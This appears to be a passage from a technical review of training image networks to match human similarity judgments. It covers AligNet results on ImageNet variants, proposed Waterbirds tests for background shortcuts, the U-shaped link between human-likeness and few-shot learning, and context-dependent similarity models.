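| Test | What changes | Effect of AligNet training | Isolates a spurious cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, four versions | New kinds of the same broad class, such as different dog breeds | Gains for all the main students on all versions | No, only shifts the data |
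| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that models tend to mislabel | +5.6 points on average, +9.5 at most | No, mixes many causes of error |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur and other damage | +1.8 points on average; SigLIP models slightly worse | No, only shifts the data |
| ImageNet-R | Drawings, sculptures and other renditions | +1.4 points on average; SigLIP models slightly worse | No, changes texture along with much else |
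| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs of the same classes | No separate average given | No, only shifts the data |

ImageNet-A comes closest to testing for shortcuts, because its pictures may mislead networks by showing an object on an unusual background. But they may also mislead networks because the object is small, partly hidden or seen from an odd angle, and the average score doesn't separate these cases.

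A network can also improve on such tests and still group pictures by their background. Lu and colleagues report that an adversarially trained network still grouped pictures mainly by scene.

Newer models may have less to gain. SigLIP 2, the strongest model of this type tested, either barely changed or got worse on the ImageNet variants.

One-shot accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset after AligNet training, but most of the improvement also appeared in students of the unaligned teacher. Aligning the teacher with human judgments added a small, consistent benefit, improving results in 80 of 110 combinations. On BREEDS, the teacher itself improved after training on its own labels, and some students overtook it on one version of the benchmark. The AligNet team take this as suggestive evidence that the human judgments contributed.

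The aligned students also show that a human-like similarity structure does not guarantee accurate classification. After training, the ViT-B and SigLIP students agreed with people almost equally well on THINGS, at 60.5 and 62.5 percent, but on ImageNet-A they classified 15.2 and 37 percent of pictures correctly. Another student, trained from random weights on AligNet alone, came close to the others on THINGS. When learning ImageNet classes from one example each, it reached about 27 percent accuracy, compared with 56 percent for SigLIP.

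### Testing for a background shortcut

Neither gLocal nor AligNet has a published result on a benchmark that separates objects from their backgrounds, and there seem to be none for other models trained toward human similarity. The central prediction, that such training makes models rely less on shortcuts, is therefore untested.

The standard Waterbirds benchmark would be suitable. It puts cut-out birds on pictures of land or water, and a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The important score is worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classifies worst. That will usually be one of the rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land.

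*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) tested, on Waterbirds, frozen features from three networks, including a DINOv2 the same size as AligNet's student. The aligned networks are public, so researchers could train the same classifier on features from the original DINOv2, the student of the unaligned teacher and the aligned student. If only the aligned student had better worst-group accuracy, the human judgments would be the likely reason. Researchers would need to keep the fitting method constant or repeat the fit many times, because linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on the same features can have very different worst-group accuracy.

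There is reason to expect this training to help somewhat. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) shows that networks often learn the intended cue even when their answers follow the background. A network trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4 percent, but networks trained on Waterbirds reached close to 94 percent when the backgrounds were removed from the test pictures. Since such a network has already learned about birds, an alignment method would only have to make the bird easier for a classifier to use than the background, as in the example with the shrunken background number.

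*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) found that worst-group accuracy dropped substantially when a network's representation held a lot of information about the spurious cue, especially when it held more about that cue than about the class. This happened even when the representation also held plenty of information about the class. The paper's remedy is a form of contrastive training that doesn't use human similarity judgments, so it supports changing a network's similarities but not using people as the standard.

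### Models that differ from people and still learn well

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, argue that moderately human-like models should do worse than both the most and the least human-like ones. If so, divergence from humans is not a reliable sign of a fault.

They imagine Alice describing a new object to Bob, who can't see it. Both know the same n objects, each described by d numbers, and Alice answers questions such as "Is the new object closer to the cup than to the chair?" Each answer carries one bit of information, but Bob interprets it using his own sense of similarity. If he and Alice disagree on a fraction ε of such comparisons, the useful information per answer is

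C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

Bob needs on the order of d log(n)/C answers from Alice to place the object. When the two always agree, C is 1. At 10 percent disagreement C is 0.53, so Bob needs almost twice as many answers, and at 25 percent he needs more than five times as many. At 50 percent C is zero and the answers are useless. Above 50 percent C rises again, because if Bob knows that Alice's answers are usually the reverse of his own, he can flip them. Ease of learning therefore forms a U when plotted against agreement.

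Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image classifiers with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. The table shows average accuracy for three groups of five models, ranked by the correlation between their similarities and people's.

| Test | Most human-like | Nearest the average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
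| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Few-shot learning performance on CIFAR-100 also had a U-shaped relationship with similarity to humans. A rule that flagged the five least human-like models would therefore have selected networks that perform much better than average on difficult images. These would probably be false alarms, although none of the tests determines whether a model has learned a shortcut.

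The result for human-like models is encouraging, but it comes from groups of only five models. Across all 491 models, distance from the average in either direction correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.24) with accuracy on the three tests after controlling for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, explaining at most 6 percent of the variation.

The U-shaped result also matches the theory less closely than it seems to. In the theory, learning is hardest when a model agrees with people on half of the comparisons, as it would by guessing. The analysis instead puts the bottom of the U at the average model's level of agreement, and networks usually do better than chance. In the AligNet study, for example, every original network had a positive correlation with similarity ratings from the same source. The least human-like of the 491 models were therefore probably closer to chance than the average ones, rather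 than reliably opposed to people, and the theory predicts that they should learn worst.

A simpler explanation is that some training methods produce capable networks with unusual similarity structures. All the BEiT models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, had very low agreement with people but high few-shot accuracy. If they made up much of the bottom group, the left side of the U would mostly reflect one family of models. The false alarms would still matter, because a developer might well be testing a BEiT model.

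Sucholutsky and Griffiths also warn that a model trained to match people may reproduce or amplify their social biases. For example, training a network to match human judgments of faces would probably make it represent sex and ethnicity more prominently.

### When the context changes the answer

Both alignment methods give each pair of pictures one fixed similarity, but people's answers depend on what else they have in mind. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* gives the example of choosing the odd one out from pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities picks the dog, because the other two are vehicles. When a picture of a deer accompanies the three, people pick the canoe, because the dog and cart pictures both contain animals.

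The study used data from an experiment in which people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The researchers combined those two with one of the pictures that the person had not chosen, and treated that one as the odd one out. Their model uses the central picture c to compute a matrix A_c, then measures the similarity of pictures i and j as

s(i,j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

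where xᵢ and xⱼ are the pictures' transformed activations. The matrix can give more weight to animal features when the central picture is a deer and to vehicle features when it is a truck.

The team tried this on three networks that AligNet had already aligned with people. Refitting a fixed transformation to the new judgments raised the networks' accuracy by at most 2.4 points, to between 58.5 and 59.8 percent. Letting the similarities depend on the central picture raised it to between 67.2 and 68.7 percent.

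The way the triplets were built probably exaggerates the benefit. People judged only which pictures resembled the central picture and never compared the three pictures with one another, so a model could often succeed by finding the one least like the centre. A model could still fall well short of a fixed human standard only because the people had a different context in mind, and a strict cut-off would then raise a false alarm.

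Showing people context pictures could also make the comparison more useful. To check whether a network classifies cows by the grass around them, researchers could show people several cows on different backgrounds next to each triplet, so that the animal is the only thing the context pictures share. A single picture of a cow on grass wouldn't be enough, because people might reasonably compare the pictures in the triplet by their grass.
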